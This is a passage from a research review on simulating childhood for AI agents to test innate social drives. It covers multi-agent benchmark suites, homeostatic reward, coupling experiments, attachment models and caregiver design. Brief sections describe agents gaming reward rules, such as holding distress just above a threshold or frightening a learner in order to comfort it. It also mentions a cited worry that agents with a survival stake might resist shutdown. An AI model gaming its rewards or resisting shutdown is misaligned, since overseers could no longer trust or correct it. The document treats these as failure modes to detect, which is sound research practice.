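*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at the same entries. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the cooperative abilities it required, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues estimated how well each entry did when a given ability was required, and a base rate for when it was not. The top entries stood out mainly for high base rates, so they did best where cooperation didn't matter. Some lower-ranked entries did better where reciprocity or following a convention was required.

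The individual ability estimates are rough, since some labels applied to few scenarios and several always occurred together. They also come from the same score, so an agent that does well in a scenario labelled "reciprocity" may have found another way to collect apples.

Reporting the strangers' average return alongside the agents' own would help a lot. Leibo and colleagues did this in 2021 and found that strangers generally earned more with prosocial agents, even though those agents scored lower. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents had not learned the tasks and so made poor partners. The strangers' return still doesn't show why an agent helps, because it may do so only when it expects something back.

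### Fast suites

At ten steps a second, a billion steps is about a sixth of an 18-year childhood. But a Melting Pot agent's billion steps are split into about a million separate episodes, most of them 1,000 steps (100 seconds) long. Running that many steps also takes a lot of hardware or a lot of time, so several newer suites use JAX, a Google library that can run thousands of copies of a simulated world at once on graphics processors.

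*JaxMARL* (2023) introduced a broad library of this kind, with fast versions of existing multi-agent environments and a new one, STORM, which turns simple two-choice games into grid worlds. In most of the library's environments, agents work towards a shared goal, so a selfish agent has the same reason to help as a caring one.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of nine environments focused on conflicts between private and common interests. Most are simplified from Melting Pot, including Clean Up. On a machine with 14 processors and one Nvidia A100 graphics card, agents trained at least 50 times faster than in Melting Pot 2.0. As part of the simplification, agents see a grid of numbers instead of a picture, so a drive that depends on a partner's expression would not work unless the designer added a code for that expression.

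SocialJax has two other features that suit tests of social drives. It counts behaviour as well as reward, for example how much river the agents clean, or how many blue mushrooms they eat. Blue mushrooms reward everyone except the eater, so an agent with no social drive has no direct reason to touch them. The suite also includes a method called reward exchange, in which each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then learns from

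Uᵢ = s·rᵢ + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) × (the sum of the others' rewards)

Dividing the weight on one partner by the weight on oneself gives the coupling weight, w = (1 − s)/(s(n − 1)). In seven-player Clean Up, w = 0.25 requires s = 0.4. A designer can therefore vary the strength of a simple social drive without writing new code. However, the drive responds to a partner's reward and not to its need, so feeding a partner that has just eaten is as rewarding as feeding one that is starving.

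Speed figures for these suites need careful reading. Guo and colleagues measured total steps per second across up to 4,096 copies of a world running side by side, with the agents acting at random, so the figures leave out the time that learning takes. Extra copies help an experimenter who wants many short lives, but they don't make any one life go faster. If 4,096 copies together managed 10 million steps a second, for example, each would advance by about 2,440 steps a second. A childhood of 3.3 billion steps would then take nearly 16 days, not the five and a half minutes you would get by dividing by the combined speed. The experimenter would have 4,096 grown-up learners at the end, which is excellent for statistics.

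### Large worlds, graded choices and bodily needs

Neural MMO is inspired by online role-playing games. It puts over a hundred agents on one large map, where they have to find food and water to survive, and can fight and trade. Trivedi and colleagues mention one of its contests as an earlier test of bargaining. Neural MMO offers far more potential partners than the other suites. However, its standard episodes are only about as long as Melting Pot's, so a designer interested in long friendships would have to extend them and stop the world from resetting.

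*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) describes a suite of environments for partners who both cooperate and compete. The environments have no map or bodies, and agents choose amounts on a continuous scale instead of picking from a few actions. This would suit testing a drive that makes the learner somewhat more generous, since the change might not show up in a choice between helping and not helping.

In 2022 three people in Hamburg launched aintelope, a project based directly on Byrnes's ideas, to find out whether a few innate instincts could produce complex behaviour, and eventually prosocial behaviour. They collected more than 60 candidate instincts and built a toy world containing one simple agent. They used PettingZoo, a standard interface between multi-agent worlds and learning programs, but groups of agents were still only planned at that stage. The project's later public work includes gridworld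 tests where agents must keep several needs in balance and share resources. These tests are closer in spirit to a test of innate drives than anything in Melting Pot, but they are still far from simulating a childhood.

### The suites beside a childhood

The table compares the standard versions of the main suites with the childhood described earlier. A designer can change most of these settings with some effort.

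| | Human childhood | Melting Pot | SocialJax | Neural MMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode length | 3.3 × 10⁹ steps at ten a second, no resets | Usually 1,000 steps, sometimes 2,000 | Short episodes with resets | About 1,000 steps |
| Lasting identities | The same few carers for years | Within an episode; in some games all players look alike | Within an episode | Within an episode |
| Number of partners | 42 to 59 others in the two BaYaka camps | 1 to 15 | 1 in Coins, more in other games | Over 100 |
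| Ageing | From helpless infant to adult | None | None | None, though skills improve |
| Bodily needs | Food, warmth, sleep, contact | Rare; food is usually just reward | None | Food and water |
| Communication | Speech, faces, touch | No language; players see what others do | No language; players see what others do | Short coded messages |
| Kin | Parents, siblings, grandparents | None | None | None |

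The number of partners is the easiest row to match, and probably the least important. No suite comes close to matching the first two rows, which correspond to some of the best-supported items in the ranking of what to build first. A learner can't become attached to a caregiver who disappears after 1,000 steps, however realistic the caregiver is. Longer episodes solve only part of this problem, because the learner must also remember and recognise the caregiver, and the baseline agents in Melting Pot learn from stretches of experience only 100 steps long.

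### Matching the platform to the drive

The best way to choose is to write down what the drive has to detect in a partner, and what has to happen between the agent and its partner before the drive can make a difference. Any platform that can't support both, even after reasonable changes, can be ruled out. Among the rest, the fastest is usually best, because testing a drive takes many runs with and without it.

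- If the drive responds to what others gain or lose, SocialJax will do with little change. Clean Up and the mushroom game are good places to start.
- If the drive concerns how much to give, and location and appearance don't matter, Coopetition-Gym is simpler.
- If the drive responds to hunger, distress or approval, none of these suites shows the learner what it needs to see. A small purpose-built gridworld is better, with partners whose inner states vary and show. Writing it in JAX will save time later.
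- If the drive attaches the learner to particular individuals, the world must run for a long time without resets and keep the same characters. The speed of a single copy then matters more than the total over thousands. Neural MMO is worth adapting if the learner also has to choose its friends from a crowd, but a small gridworld is easier to control if a few caregivers are enough.
- If the drive depends on touch or on following someone's gaze, a gridworld is too crude, and the designer should look at simulators of an infant's body.

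Most of the innate social drives that interest Byrnes fall under the third and fourth of these headings, so their designers will probably have to build their own gridworld. They can still test the learner as Melting Pot does, by training a few extra partners, keeping them away from the learner throughout its childhood, and introducing them at the end. Unlike Melting Pot, they should let the learner keep learning after it meets these partners. They should also record what happens to the new partners as well as to the learner.

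## Giving the agent a body, needs and a long dependency

In most published suites, food is only a source of points. An agent gains as much from its thousandth apple as from its first, and it never meets a partner who needs the apple more. Sympathy and similar drives respond to need, so a designer building a gridworld to test them must first give the learner and its partners bodies that can run short of something.

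### Reward as relief

The usual method is homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin (2014) set out in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. The designer gives the agent one or more internal quantities, such as energy and temperature, and a set point for each, which is the level the body should stay near. The agent's level of need, D, is its distance from these set points. (Keramati and Gutkin call D the drive.) The reward is the amount by which D falls from one step to the next:

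rₜ₊₁ = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

where β is a positive constant that sets the size of the rewards. Eating is rewarding if the agent is hungry, and getting hungrier is punishing.

The way the designer measures distance from the set point affects how much reward a meal brings. If energy has a set point of 0, D is the square of the energy level and β is 100, a meal that adds 0.1 brings a reward of 9 to an agent at −0.5 and 3 to an agent at −0.2, while an agent already at 0 loses 1 by overeating. If D were the plain distance, the two hungry agents would both get 10. Keramati and Gutkin prefer a curved measure because food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. A drive to help the neediest partner first also depends on a curved measure.

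The discount factor has a second job here. With β = 1, the discounted rewards add up to

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The last term is a weighted average of the agent's future need, so the agent earns the most reward by keeping its need low throughout. If γ were 1, the intermediate levels of need would cancel out and only the first and last would count. An agent could then half-starve for years and lose no reward, as long as it ended well fed. Raising γ so that the learner values long friendships will probably also make it tolerate longer spells of hunger.

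### Seeing hunger and sharing it

Yoshida and Man (2025) used this kind of reward in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* to find out when an agent will feed a hungry partner. Their simplest world imitates an experiment by the primatologist Frans de Waal, in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one could reach it. One agent, the Possessor, always has food, while the other, the Partner, has none and cannot act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step, a High agent has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until it eats. The Possessor can EAT, which sets its own energy to High, or PASS, which does the same for the Partner.

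Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, with 20 training runs in each:

| Condition | Possessor sees the Partner's energy | Partner's need counts in the Possessor's reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Hardly ever shares |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Hardly ever shares |
| Affective | No | Yes | Shares often, whether or not the Partner is hungry |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Shares mainly when the Partner is hungry |

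In the last two conditions, the Possessor's level of need was its own plus half the Partner's (a coupling weight w of 0.5). Only these coupled Possessors kept both agents going for long. An episode ended when either agent had been Low for ten steps in a row, so even an uncoupled agent could in principle have a reason to help.

A one-step calculation shows why coupling can lead an agent to share. Yoshida and Man set D to −ln 0.95 (about 0.05) for a High agent and −ln 0.05 (about 3.00) for a Low one, a difference of 2.94. Suppose that the Possessor is High, the Partner is Low, β is 1 and w is 0.5. Passing the food relieves the Partner, which is worth 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47 to the Possessor. It also leaves the Possessor with a 10% chance of dropping to Low, which eating would have prevented, and that risk reduces the gain by 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29. Over this one step, sharing is better than eating when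 w exceeds 0.1. If both agents are Low, eating gains the Possessor 2.94 and passing gains it 1.47, so it feeds itself first unless w is above 1.

The second world is a row of five squares with food at the right-hand end and the Partner trapped at the left. The Possessor has to fetch a meal, carry it across and hand it over. Energy is now continuous, with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 a step, a meal adds 0.1, and the episode ends if either agent leaves the range from −1 to 1. In the third world, both agents move about a two-dimensional field and either can feed the other. An agent whose energy drops below −0.7 cannot move until its partner feeds it, and accidents occasionally put a healthy agent in that state. In one recorded episode, an agent collected a pellet and brought it back to its immobilised partner, which could then move again. In both worlds, agents helped when their needs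 were coupled, and seeing the partner's need without coupling made no difference.

In all of these runs, any information about the Partner's energy came straight from the simulator. Yoshida and Man then repeated the runs in the first two worlds with the Partner's energy hidden. The same fixed formula converted each agent's energy into an outward expression, a list of five numbers. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to the Partner's expression.

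This worked well in the row of squares. With a trained decoder, pairs in the full condition survived an average of 2,625 steps when the Possessor observed the raw expression and 2,812 when it observed the decoded energy. Pairs in the cognitive condition lasted about 350 steps. An unfed Partner that started at its set point would starve after 333 steps, so these Possessors apparently let it starve. Coupled pairs with an untrained, random decoder still averaged more than 1,100 steps, and Yoshida and Man do not know why. The method also requires both agents to express hunger in the same way, which an AI and a person would not.

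### Choosing the coupling weight

A w of 0.5 was enough in these worlds but would not be enough everywhere. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) tested miniature versions of the first two, using a hand-written planner that doesn't learn and letting the episode continue if the partner died. In the one-step food-sharing task, the planner switched from eating the food to passing it only when w reached about 0.91. In a corridor where it had to fetch the food, it helped at 0.25, the lowest nonzero weight tested.

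When Sanyal raised the energy needed to stay alive in the corridor, no coupling weight up to 1 produced any help. An experimenter who saw only those runs might conclude that coupling doesn't work, when the partner may have been impossible to save in time. A scripted agent that always helps is worth running in a new world before any learner. If it can't keep both agents alive, a learner's failure to help isn't evidence against coupling. In Yoshida and Man's row of squares, a delivery takes ten steps there and back. The two agents together use 0.06 units of energy in that time and the meal supplies 0.1, which is enough to keep both alive.

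Sanyal also fed the planner a false reading of the partner's energy, and the planner stopped helping. This simple control would suit any coupling experiment, because it shows whether the help depends on the partner's actual state. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) describes a related model in which cooperation likewise comes mainly from the weight an agent puts on the other's welfare, not just from learning to predict the other.

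### Whether vulnerability is enough

Coupling is a social drive that a designer has to build in. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that care could also grow out of having a body. Their agent is vulnerable, meaning the world can damage its senses, limbs or decision-making, and mortal, meaning it can enter a state it never recovers from. They argue that to survive for long in such a world, an agent should keep as many options open as it can. Other agents can add to those options or take them away, so a far-sighted agent has a reason to keep useful partners alive and capable. It may even come to treat a reliable partner as an extension of itself, because it has no fixed boundary between itself and the world and its control over its own body is also imperfect.

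Christov-Moore and colleagues report no experiments of their own. They cite a simulation in which an agent that seeks the most varied future gives up some of its freedom so that a pet can move around. This happens when the agent's representation includes the pet's states, which is arguably a kind of coupling, since a livelier pet then adds to the agent's own variety. They also cite a result that matches Yoshida and Man's, in which agents that had to stay healthy to survive helped only when coupled, so having a body that could fail wasn't enough to make them help.

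Still, Yoshida and Man's experiments were not a fair test of the longer argument. In the first two worlds, the Partner could never do anything for the Possessor, so an uncoupled Possessor gained nothing from feeding it except a delay to the shared ending. In the field, each agent might one day need the other, but the chance of an accident was only 0.0005 per step. With γ set to 0.99, an agent gave little weight to rewards much more than 100 steps away, and its chance of an accident in that time was about 5%, so a partner's future help was worth very little to it.

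To test the argument properly, an experimenter could leave out the coupling, raise γ and make accidents common. If the agents learned to rescue each other, the experimenter could permanently disable one of them and see whether the other kept feeding it. An agent that helps in order to keep its options open would probably stop. Christov-Moore and colleagues also acknowledge the risk that their approach, by giving an agent a stake in its own survival, might lead it to resist shutdown.

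### Does attachment need dependency?

The learners in these experiments give help, whereas a child spends its first years receiving it. John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, thought natural selection had equipped infants to seek out a particular caregiver when something is wrong. As Cittern, Nolte and colleagues (2018) summarise his theory in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivators of attachment under active inference*, hunger, pain or a threat makes the infant seek closeness, and over many such occasions the infant forms an expectation of how far it can rely on that person.

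Mary Ainsworth's Strange Situation, the test the Bucharest team used, sorts infants by how they react when the caregiver leaves and returns. Secure infants are upset by the separation, then calm down quickly and go back to exploring. Ambivalent infants want the caregiver but resist comfort. Avoidant infants ignore the caregiver's return and look untroubled, although several studies have found a raised heart rate. A small fourth group, called disorganised, behaves in contradictory ways. Because avoidant infants may be distressed without showing it, scoring a simulated learner on its behaviour alone could be misleading. In a simulation, the experimenter can also log the learner's inner distress.

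Many psychologists of the time thought that infants become attached to caregivers because caregivers feed them. Bowlby rejected this explanation and treated attachment as a separate system. Harry Harlow tested the feeding explanation in the 1950s by taking infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers and giving each one two dummies, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Some infants got milk from the wire dummy and others from the cloth one. Both groups spent most of their time clinging to the cloth dummy, and frightened infants ran to it. Contact therefore mattered apart from food, but contact was not enough, since monkeys that grew up with only a cloth dummy behaved very abnormally towards other monkeys.

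Most computer models of attachment leave out food. Cittern and colleagues simulated a stressed infant that can seek its caregiver openly, approach in a guarded way, or stay away. Seeking the caregiver openly lowers the infant's stress by 2 if the caregiver responds and raises it by 2 if not. A guarded approach lowers it by 0.75 or raises it by 0.9, and staying away leaves it unchanged. The infants started without knowing how responsive their caregiver was. After 500 short encounters, infants whose caregiver responded 90% of the time sought the caregiver openly, those at 40% approached guardedly, and those at 10% stayed away. Cittern and colleagues identify these strategies with secure, ambivalent and avoidant attachment, respectively.

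The simulated infants adopt the guarded strategy because they value reducing their uncertainty, which most learners do not. At 40%, the expected change in comfort is −0.4 for seeking, −0.24 for a guarded approach and 0 for staying away, so an ordinary reward-maximiser would stay away. But an infant that stays away learns nothing about its caregiver. A designer who wants ambivalence in an ordinary learner must either add a reward for information or make the guarded approach more rewarding.

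*Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot* (Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero, 2014) describes a small humanoid robot whose arousal level rose when it saw unfamiliar objects and fell when it saw a human face or felt a touch on the head. When arousal got too high, the robot looked for a person. Comfort wore off quickly in a "needy" version and lasted in an "independent" one. With an automated caregiver that always responded, the independent robot took 140 seconds to pass twice along a table crowded with objects, and the needy one took 170. The needy robot stopped for longer at new objects and, according to Hiolle and colleagues, learned them better. The paper also describes earlier simulations by Dean Petters, in which an infant approaches its carer when an Anxiety variable is high and receives Warmth if the carer is responsive. Attachment patterns resembling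 Ainsworth's emerged in those simulations too.

The match with Ainsworth's categories is weaker evidence than it looks, because the modellers knew which patterns they wanted to produce. Cittern's infant also has only one caregiver, and the robot accepts any face as a caregiver. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) counts a bond as an attachment only if the individual prefers this partner to a comparable stranger, turns to it under stress and uses it as a base for exploring. By that standard, these models show how an agent might learn to use a source of comfort, but they don't test attachment to a particular partner.

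Attachment therefore probably doesn't come from depending on someone for food. The Romanian institutions fed their children, but few of those children formed a full attachment. Some dependency does seem to matter, because in all of these models the caregiver can relieve a distress that the infant can't quickly relieve alone. Nobody has tested this by removing that dependency while keeping everything else the same. None of this work shows that receiving care makes a learner more caring either, and Yoshida and Man's coupled Possessors shared food without ever having depended on anyone.

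### Settings for a first build

Four needs are probably enough to begin with. The table gives one possible arrangement, which is a matter of judgement.

| Need | What disturbs it | What restores it in infancy | What changes with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Every step, and more when moving | A caregiver brings food | The learner finds a growing share of its meals |
| Warmth | Night and bad weather | A caregiver holds the learner or carries it to shelter | It can walk to shelter |
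| Rest | Time awake | Sleep, while a caregiver keeps watch | It can choose a safe place |
| Calm | Hunger, pain, strange things, being alone | Contact with a caregiver, or a long wait | It calms down faster by itself |

The experimenter should vary the length of the dependency. A reasonable starting point is to make the learner wholly dependent for the first ninth of its childhood, the equivalent of the two years that mattered most in Bucharest, and then let it gradually become able to meet all its needs alone. Some learners should have a much shorter dependency and others none, with the same caregivers around them. Comparing these groups would begin to show whether attachment needs dependency, and whether a coupling drive works better in a learner that somebody once looked after.

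A shortage should weaken the learner before killing it. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest blurring an agent's senses or reducing its strength as its energy runs down, which gives a caregiver time to respond. In Yoshida and Man's field, an agent immobilised at −0.7 loses 0.001 a step and has 300 steps before it dies at −1. If a caregiver took 400 steps to arrive, every immobilised learner would die first, whatever its drives.

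Comfort should be a separate need from food, so that feeding a frightened learner reduces its hunger but not its fear. The designer can then copy Harlow's experiment by having one caregiver feed the learner and another hold it, and seeing which one it runs to. A reward for being held is itself an innate social drive, so learners with and without the candidate drive must both have it.

The designer also has to decide whose touch calms the learner. If anyone's touch works equally well, the learner has no reason to prefer one caregiver except that some come more reliably than others. If only a familiar partner's touch works, the preference is partly built in, and finding it later proves little. Letting anyone's touch work is therefore better for an experiment on how attachments form, though restricting it to a familiar partner is acceptable if the experiment is about something else and just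 needs an attached learner.

Separation should raise the learner's distress and leave the absent caregiver unable to relieve it, while other partners keep the learner fed and warm. Otherwise its reaction could just be hunger. Brief absences at several ages, each covered by an unfamiliar but equally responsive partner, would show whether the learner misses this particular caregiver or only the care. After each reunion, the experimenter should record whether the learner approaches the caregiver and how soon it resumes exploring. Long separations need more caution, because a learner that learns continuously may take the absence as evidence that seeking comfort no longer works and stop seeking it before the caregiver returns.

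## Building caregivers: scripted, learned or operated by people

A learner with the needs described above will die unless a caregiver feeds it, and it can't form an attachment unless a caregiver comes when it is upset. The caregiver can follow a script, which may be a list of rules or a recording of a real person's movements, it can learn its behaviour as the learner does, or a person can control it.

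### Recorded care

A gridworld can represent being held only as a number that increases. Designers who want physical contact between bodies can use MIMo, a simulated infant that runs on the physics simulator MuJoCo. *MIMo* (2023) describes the original version, which is the size of an 18-month-old and has a body of simple rigid shapes, two eyes, touch sensors, and senses of balance and joint position. *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (López, Lenz and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that lets the experimenter choose any age from birth to 24 months and adjusts the infant's size, weight, strength and eyesight to match. The experimenter sets the age at the start of an experiment, so simulating growth requires moving the same learner into a larger body in stages.

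MIMo is normally simulated alone. *BabyBench* (López, Marcel and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a set of tests covering over 30 infant behaviours. The first BabyBench competition, in Prague, had two tasks, touching the body and watching the hands (BabyBench, 2025). *Baby Sophia* (Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2025) trained an infant on both with rewards for novelty. The infant touched 32 of the 34 body parts counted and kept its left hand in view of both eyes more than 98% of the time, but it almost never looked at its right hand. Curiosity can evidently teach an infant a good deal about its body without any company. The Bucharest results still give good reason not to start the learner in isolation, even if adding the caregiver after this stage would save time.

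*Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (Vaculinova and Hoffmann, 2026) adds a caregiver who holds MIMo, a simulated infant. The caregiver is an adult woman with jointed limbs and average proportions, and users can resize her to match a particular person. To animate her, the researchers recorded an actor in a motion-capture suit holding and caressing a newborn-sized doll. The recorded positions of the suit's 43 markers pull the simulated caregiver through the same movements. MIMo is limp and moves only when gravity or the caregiver's body moves it.

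They recorded eight scenarios of up to 40 seconds each, about four minutes in total. In three the actor holds the doll in her arms, in two she supports it on her shoulder, in two she holds it to her chest and strokes its back, and in one she holds it away from her, face to face. During a replay, the software logs the force and location of each contact, and whether the infant is touching itself, the caregiver or something else. A drive that rewards being held needs to identify what the infant is touching, because otherwise the learner could satisfy it by leaning on a wall.

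To check the contacts, Vaculinova and Hoffmann covered the actor's upper body in wet, skin-safe paint, had her hold the doll in three still poses, and compared the paint marks with the simulated touches. The simulation found most of the touched areas, though sometimes slightly out of place. It mainly missed contacts with the head. The simulated head is a sphere, a poor match for a real head, and the markers on the doll's head kept it from settling into the actor's arms. A designer can't use these recordings as they stand to find out whether a learner likes having its head cradled.

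They also compared how often the infant's hands touched its own body with counts from videos of real infants. The rates were broadly similar, but this is weak support for the simulation because the real infants were lying on their backs exploring, whereas the caregiver's arms were squeezing the simulated infant's limbs against its body. Replaying all eight scenarios with a two-month-old body was more informative. The larger infant didn't nestle in the caregiver's arms as the newborn had, so more of the contact was on its torso and less on its legs. The same recording can give quite different experiences to learners of different ages.

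The main limitation is that the infant can't influence the caregiver. If the infant cried, the caregiver would keep swaying, and if it could move and wriggled free, the caregiver would keep stroking the place where its back had been. *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids* (2026) describes a way to transfer a real infant's movements from a single video to MIMo, but a recorded infant and a recorded caregiver still wouldn't respond to each other. Vaculinova and Hoffmann suggest letting both partners generate their own movements as the next step.

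Once made, recordings are easy to replay, and every learner gets the same treatment. They are useful for checking that a drive's built-in detectors work, for example that the signal for "someone is holding me" comes on during a hug and stays off when the learner lies on the floor.

### Rules that respond

A caregiver that follows rules can at least react to the learner. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) provides a set of gridworlds with scripted partners based on experiments with young children. In a typical one, the learner must find an apple in one of two boxes, and opening the wrong box locks both. The partner knows where the apple is but helps only after the learner makes eye contact, says "Help, please", or does both. It then points to the right box, names its colour, says "hot" or "cold" as the learner moves, or demonstrates what to do.

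The learner may pick up the script without understanding the partner. Kovač and colleagues trained agents to follow pointing with five kinds of object, and separately taught them to open a door when no partner was present. The agents succeeded 95.2% of the time on the training problems. When the partner pointed to one of two doors, they succeeded 45.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. These were small networks from 2023, and a larger learner might do better. The result shows why a designer should keep some situations out of training and use them as a test, because the agents would have seemed to understand pointing if they hadn't been tested on the doors.

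A second experiment is relevant to whether receiving care teaches a learner to give it. Kovač and colleagues used a task in which one partner passed a marble and the other pushed it the rest of the way to a machine that dispensed apples. They trained some agents in the second role with a partner, and others with the marble already in place. Children who have learned one role in a similar game learn the other faster, but the agents that had worked with a partner learned the first role slightly more slowly than the others, probably because they had got used to waiting. If the same is true of care, a learner could spend years with an excellent scripted caregiver and learn only to wait for care, not to give it.

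A good script should also give less help as the learner improves, an approach psychologists call scaffolding. In another SocialAI experiment, the agents had to make eye contact, ask for help and then follow "hot" and "cold" hints. Agents that trained only on this full task never mastered it, but those that also practised on easier versions did. They learned faster when the partner simply fetched the apple in some of the easier versions. Similarly, in *Less is More* (2025), a simulated infant learned pointing more quickly when its caregiver accepted vague pointing at first and became stricter after each success.

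A scripted caregiver's rules need little computing time, but a person has to write every one, and the learner may discover how to exploit them. For example, if the caregiver comes whenever the learner's distress exceeds 0.7, and the learner has a drive that rewards being held, it may learn to keep its distress at 0.71. An experimenter can spot this by plotting the learner's distress over time and looking for a cluster just above the threshold. Randomly varying the threshold and the caregiver's delay makes the rule harder to exploit.

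### Caregivers that learn

A learned caregiver could respond to situations that nobody thought of, but the designer must choose what to reward it for. The caregiver needs rewards during the childhood, such as for a fall in the child's level of need. Rewarding it only for how the child turns out would give one reward per childhood. In the earlier illustration with 4,096 parallel worlds, a childhood took nearly 16 days, so ten rounds of improvement would take more than five months.

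A caregiver that earned 1 point each time it calmed the learner, and lost nothing when the learner became upset, could do best by frightening the learner and then comforting it. The homeostatic formula avoids this because a rise in need subtracts as much reward as the matching fall adds. However, a caregiver that only has to keep need low has no reason to let the learner struggle. It may bring every meal, so that the learner never finds food by itself. The learner will seem calm and well fed, but will starve soon after the caregiver leaves. A partial remedy is to reward the caregiver for the learner's condition during regular periods when the learner is left alone.

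The learner can also exploit the caregiver. If it controls its own cry, for instance, it can cry when nothing is wrong. A more serious problem for tests of social drives is that the caregiver may start rewarding the learner for behaving well. A caregiver with needs of its own might discover that it gets more food by feeding the learner only after the learner has shared, in which case the sharing would not be evidence of a social drive.

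When both partners learn together, they may also settle on a code that nobody else understands. Suppose the learner has four needs and four sounds. There are 24 ways to match each need to a different sound, and all of them work equally well for a pair that agrees. If two pairs settle on their codes independently, on average only one of the four sounds will mean the same thing in both. Communication within each pair will still look perfect, but researchers can detect a private code by swapping partners between pairs that trained separately and measuring how much worse the learners do.

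Kovač and colleagues distinguish between agents that negotiate a culture among themselves and agents that enter an existing one, and they consider the second case closer to the situation of a human infant. A designer can imitate the second case by training the caregiver with many different infants, fixing the meaning of a few innate cries, and freezing the caregiver before the real learner is introduced. Freezing also helps when comparing learners with and without the candidate drive, because a caregiver that kept learning would adapt to each child and give the two groups different upbringings.

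Some studies examine how the caregiver adapts, so they need one that can learn during the experiment. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes a simulated robot with hunger, thirst and curiosity that makes two-syllable sounds, and a caregiver that uses the robot's reactions to learn what it wants.

### Choosing when to ask for help

The learner can make up for some of a caregiver's faults if it decides for itself when to ask for help. One early rule was to ask whenever all the available actions looked about equally good. Nguyen (2024), in *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, describes robots that choose what to practise, and whether to practise alone or ask a particular teacher, by how much they have recently been improving:

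interest = κ × recent progress

Here, progress is how much the learner improves on a task through one way of learning, such as asking a certain teacher, and κ is a weight for how much effort it takes to ask that teacher and how available the teacher is. The formula favours teachers who are easier to ask only if κ is larger for them.

For example, practising alone might have a κ of 1 and asking the caregiver a κ of 0.5. If asking has been raising the learner's success rate by 6 percentage points per attempt and practising alone by 2, multiplying each gain by its κ gives scores of 3 and 2, so the learner asks. Once asking adds only 3 points, its score falls to 1.5 and the learner practises alone. Nguyen's robots behaved roughly like this, mostly imitating at first and exploring more by themselves later. They also learned what each teacher was good at, and did no worse when a teacher kept repeating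 the same few demonstrations.

A study of attachment that uses this method must give every group of learners the reward for learning from others, just as it must with the reward for being held. The reward for learning also wears off, because a learner that approaches its caregiver only for lessons will stop coming when it has nothing left to learn. An experimenter who counts all approaches might mistake this for fading attachment. Counting only approaches triggered by a fright or an injury would avoid the mistake.

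### People at the controls

A human caregiver can understand a situation that no designer foresaw. The best-known large-scale example of human-controlled partners is DeepMind's Playroom, from 2020. Two people each controlled a figure in a simulated room with toys and furniture. One made a request, such as to fetch a toy, and the other carried it out. The team recorded roughly 600,000 of these exchanges, most of them about a minute long, and trained agents to imitate both players. The recordings total somewhat over 9,000 hours, or about a tenth of a childhood's waking time. But the exchanges were unconnected, so none of them took place within a long relationship. A language model could now play one of the two roles.

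Byrnes's main objection to raising an AI with live human partners is the time it would take. He thinks a brain-like AI might run 1,000 times faster than a person, in which case 20 years of experience would take about a week. But if a human caregiver took half a second to answer, more than eight minutes would pass for the learner, so the simulation has to slow to normal speed whenever the two interact. If the upbringing included 2,000 hours of live interaction, about 2% of a childhood's waking hours, that part alone would take 83 days.

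Ten copies of the AI could talk to ten people at once and combine what they learned, which would cut the 83 days to about 8. Byrnes suspects that this would teach the AI nearly as much as ten conversations in a row, especially if the topics differed. This approach would probably work better for vocabulary than for attachment, because each person would spend only 200 hours with one copy.

An experiment also needs many learners. Two thousand hours with one learner is about a year's work for one operator, so 20 learners that have the candidate drive and 20 that don't would require 40 working years. Operators could work in parallel to finish sooner, but the total wages would be the same.

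People also get tired and bored, and Nguyen lists limited patience, attention and memory among the reasons robots learn less from human teachers than they might. An experimenter can check whether replies slow down over a shift or differ between operators. The operators must not know which learners have the candidate drive, or they may be warmer to those they expect to be affectionate.

Human teachers can be easier to learn from than skilled robots. When Nguyen taught a robot arm to place a fishing float, the human demonstrations all had a similar, simple shape, which made them easier to generalise from than the movements of a robot that had mastered the task. A few hours of human care may therefore be worth recording, even if the designer then trains a caregiver to imitate it.

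### Which caregiver to use

A rule-based caregiver is the best choice for most first experiments because the experimenter can find out exactly why it acted as it did. The table gives the main reasons to choose another kind.

| Caregiver | Choose it when | Main cost | Typical failure | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Touch or sight matters, and responses don't | Motion capture | Ignores the learner | The care is identical whatever the learner does |
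| Rules | The experiment needs control and many runs | Designer's time | The learner exploits the rules | Distress clusters at a threshold; skills fail in new situations |
| Learned | Needs are too varied for rules | Training time | Private codes, overprotection, mutual exploitation | Swap partners; remove the caregiver for a while |
| Person | Nobody can specify good care in advance | Wages and waiting | Fatigue, inconsistency, favouritism | Compare shifts, operators and groups |

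### Checking contingency first

Designers should first check that the caregiver, whichever type they choose, responds promptly to what the infant does. Developmental psychologists call a response contingent if it depends on what the child did, and contiguous if it comes soon afterwards. *Why Is Infant Language Learning Facilitated by Parental Responsiveness?* argues that both properties help infants connect words with things. In *The Role of the Caregiver's Responsiveness in Affect-Grounded Language Learning*, Lemhaouri, Cohen and Cañamero tested the idea on a robot that learned words for things that met its needs. According to *Less is More*, both properties were central to how well the robot learned.

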